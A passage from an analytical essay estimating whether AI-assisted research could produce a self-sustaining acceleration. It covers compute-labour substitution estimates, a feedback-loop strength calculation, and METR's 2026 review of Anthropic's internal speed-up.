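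This acceleration has a better theoretical basis than a constant d. It is based on a process that researchers can observe, in which AI models write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. But its size depends on whether more research labour helps when computing power is limited, and on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

AI research needs people or AI systems to think of ideas and computers to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research computing power K and labour L into research effort with the same CES form that Hanson used for his growth modes:

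F = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the relative importance of computing power, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies research labour by 1,000, computing power stays fixed, and the two inputs have equal weights.

| σ | Research effort rises by a factor of | Limit with unlimited labour |
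|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 | none |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 0.89 | 16 | about 325 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| near 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is below 1, effort cannot grow past a limit. A software-only explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that a fixed human workforce could also produce one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) had assumed that σ is exactly 1, the boundary between the two cases, and then tested that assumption.

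To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs will choose inputs so that

ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The regression gives σ = 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that the inputs are strong substitutes.

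Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power differently. Researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, so the relevant input may be the number of such experiments, calculated as research computing power divided by the amount used to train a frontier model. This adds training computing power to the regression, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

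The two answers come from the same companies and years. Computing became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Computing therefore counts as an input that became cheaper in the first regression but more expensive in the second.

The data are not good enough to show which is right, and they are especially weak for the second regression. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI estimated that, for the same company and year, experiments took 90% of research and development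 computing power and final training runs took only 10%.

The first result is also less firm than its standard error suggests. Calculating computing prices differently reduces σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness tests as qualitatively similar, but this one moves σ below 1. As the table shows, even at 0.89 effort can increase by a very large amount before the ceiling matters, so the size of σ is more useful to a forecaster than whether it is above or below 1.

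### How strong the loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to know σ by asking how much research effort rises with each improvement in AI, whatever the reason. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if staff and computing power stop growing. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

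- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the increase in research effort per ECI point;
- the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7.

They set the first at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, and they estimate the third at 6.5. The second must then be above 1/6.5, so each ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

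They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Multiplying the three quantities gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation, and changing its inputs can easily reverse the answer. They think the fourfold gain is probably too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. The table applies each figure to the same 16 points.

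| Productivity gain from AI | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if efficiency grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

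A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. If the loop strength is k, one extra unit of progress leads to k more units, then k², and so on. With staff and computing power growing at their usual rates, progress settles at

1/(1 − k)

times its former pace. A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, and 0.56 raises it 2.3 times, but in neither case does progress keep accelerating. The doubling of speed that many people associate with an intelligence explosion is therefore compatible with a loop of half the necessary strength.

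A strong feedback loop could also weaken, just as tasks that machines can't do would limit explosive economic growth. If AI could improve only one of two training processes that each use half the computing power, training could become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check. Some algorithmic improvements work only in larger models, so they would help little until companies had built more computing power.

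### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had crossed its own threshold, at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. It invited METR to examine the claim, and METR published its findings on 5 November, after 11 weeks with internal test scores, training data and staff interviews.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as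 fast with help from AI* reports that METR called this figure uncertain.

If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast by itself. On that central estimate, Anthropic's models were still slightly short of the line in October. But Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so the models may well have crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought they had.

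By the formula above, a speed-up of 1.7 implies a loop strength of about 0.42, and 1.9 implies 0.47. Both are close to the estimate from Cunningham and colleagues and below the level for a self-sustaining acceleration. They are harder to reconcile with Naam's claim in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and a speed-up of only 11% to 25%. The comparison is approximate because the formula gives the long-run pace, and a sudden improvement in AI tools could raise the pace temporarily even with a weak loop.

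METR's evidence also surprised people who expected a large effect eventually. In his commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, the case for a lasting change depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and the rate otherwise stayed the same.

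Outsiders cannot check much of the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other companies a roadmap, and promised Anthropic's own analysis. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* objects that the report uses a company's private index instead of the public one, which leaves readers to guess how far to trust it.

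Staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but progress had less than doubled in speed. Staff may have overstated their gains, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could also explain part of the difference. In the equal-weights example with σ = 0.5, twelve times the labour raises research effort by a factor of only 1.85. METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

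### When a theory should bend the trend

Researchers have good reason to trust a theory over a trend when they can measure the theory's mechanism separately and the measurement gives a size or a date. The birth rate met this standard for the 1960 population equation because it showed the maximum rate at which population could grow. The argument from unlimited horizons does not meet it because it describes only an endpoint. That argument justifies giving superexponential growth some probability, but not choosing a particular value of d or a starting date of March 2025.

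The case for a research feedback loop is stronger. Researchers have measured its parts, though crudely, and METR has found an acceleration of about the size those measurements imply. A forecaster now has good reason to expect faster progress than the trend before October 2025 suggests. Assuming that the speed-up will keep growing requires more evidence, because the central estimates of the loop are still below 1. If AI's help with research is already shortening METR's doubling times, a forecaster who fits d to those times and then adds a research multiplier would also count the same acceleration twice.

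Observations over the next year could count against a falling doubling time. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the 80% horizon reaches 16 hours in December 2026 on the d = 0.9 path and 6 hours on the exponential path. METR could easily miss a gap of that size. By December 2027, the horizon is about 1,500 hours on the d = 0.9 path and 40 hours on the exponential path. A result near 40 hours, on tasks long enough to measure it, would be strong evidence against d = 0.9, even without counting any speedup from AI's help with research.

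The test of the feedback loop is whether the line of capability scores keeps getting steeper. If the pace returned to its earlier level while companies used ever more AI in research, METR's explanation of the acceleration would probably be wrong. If the pace stayed at about twice the old rate, AI would be helping, but the loop would not be sustaining an acceleration. A self-sustaining loop would speed up progress with each generation of models, even if staff and computing power grew no faster than before.
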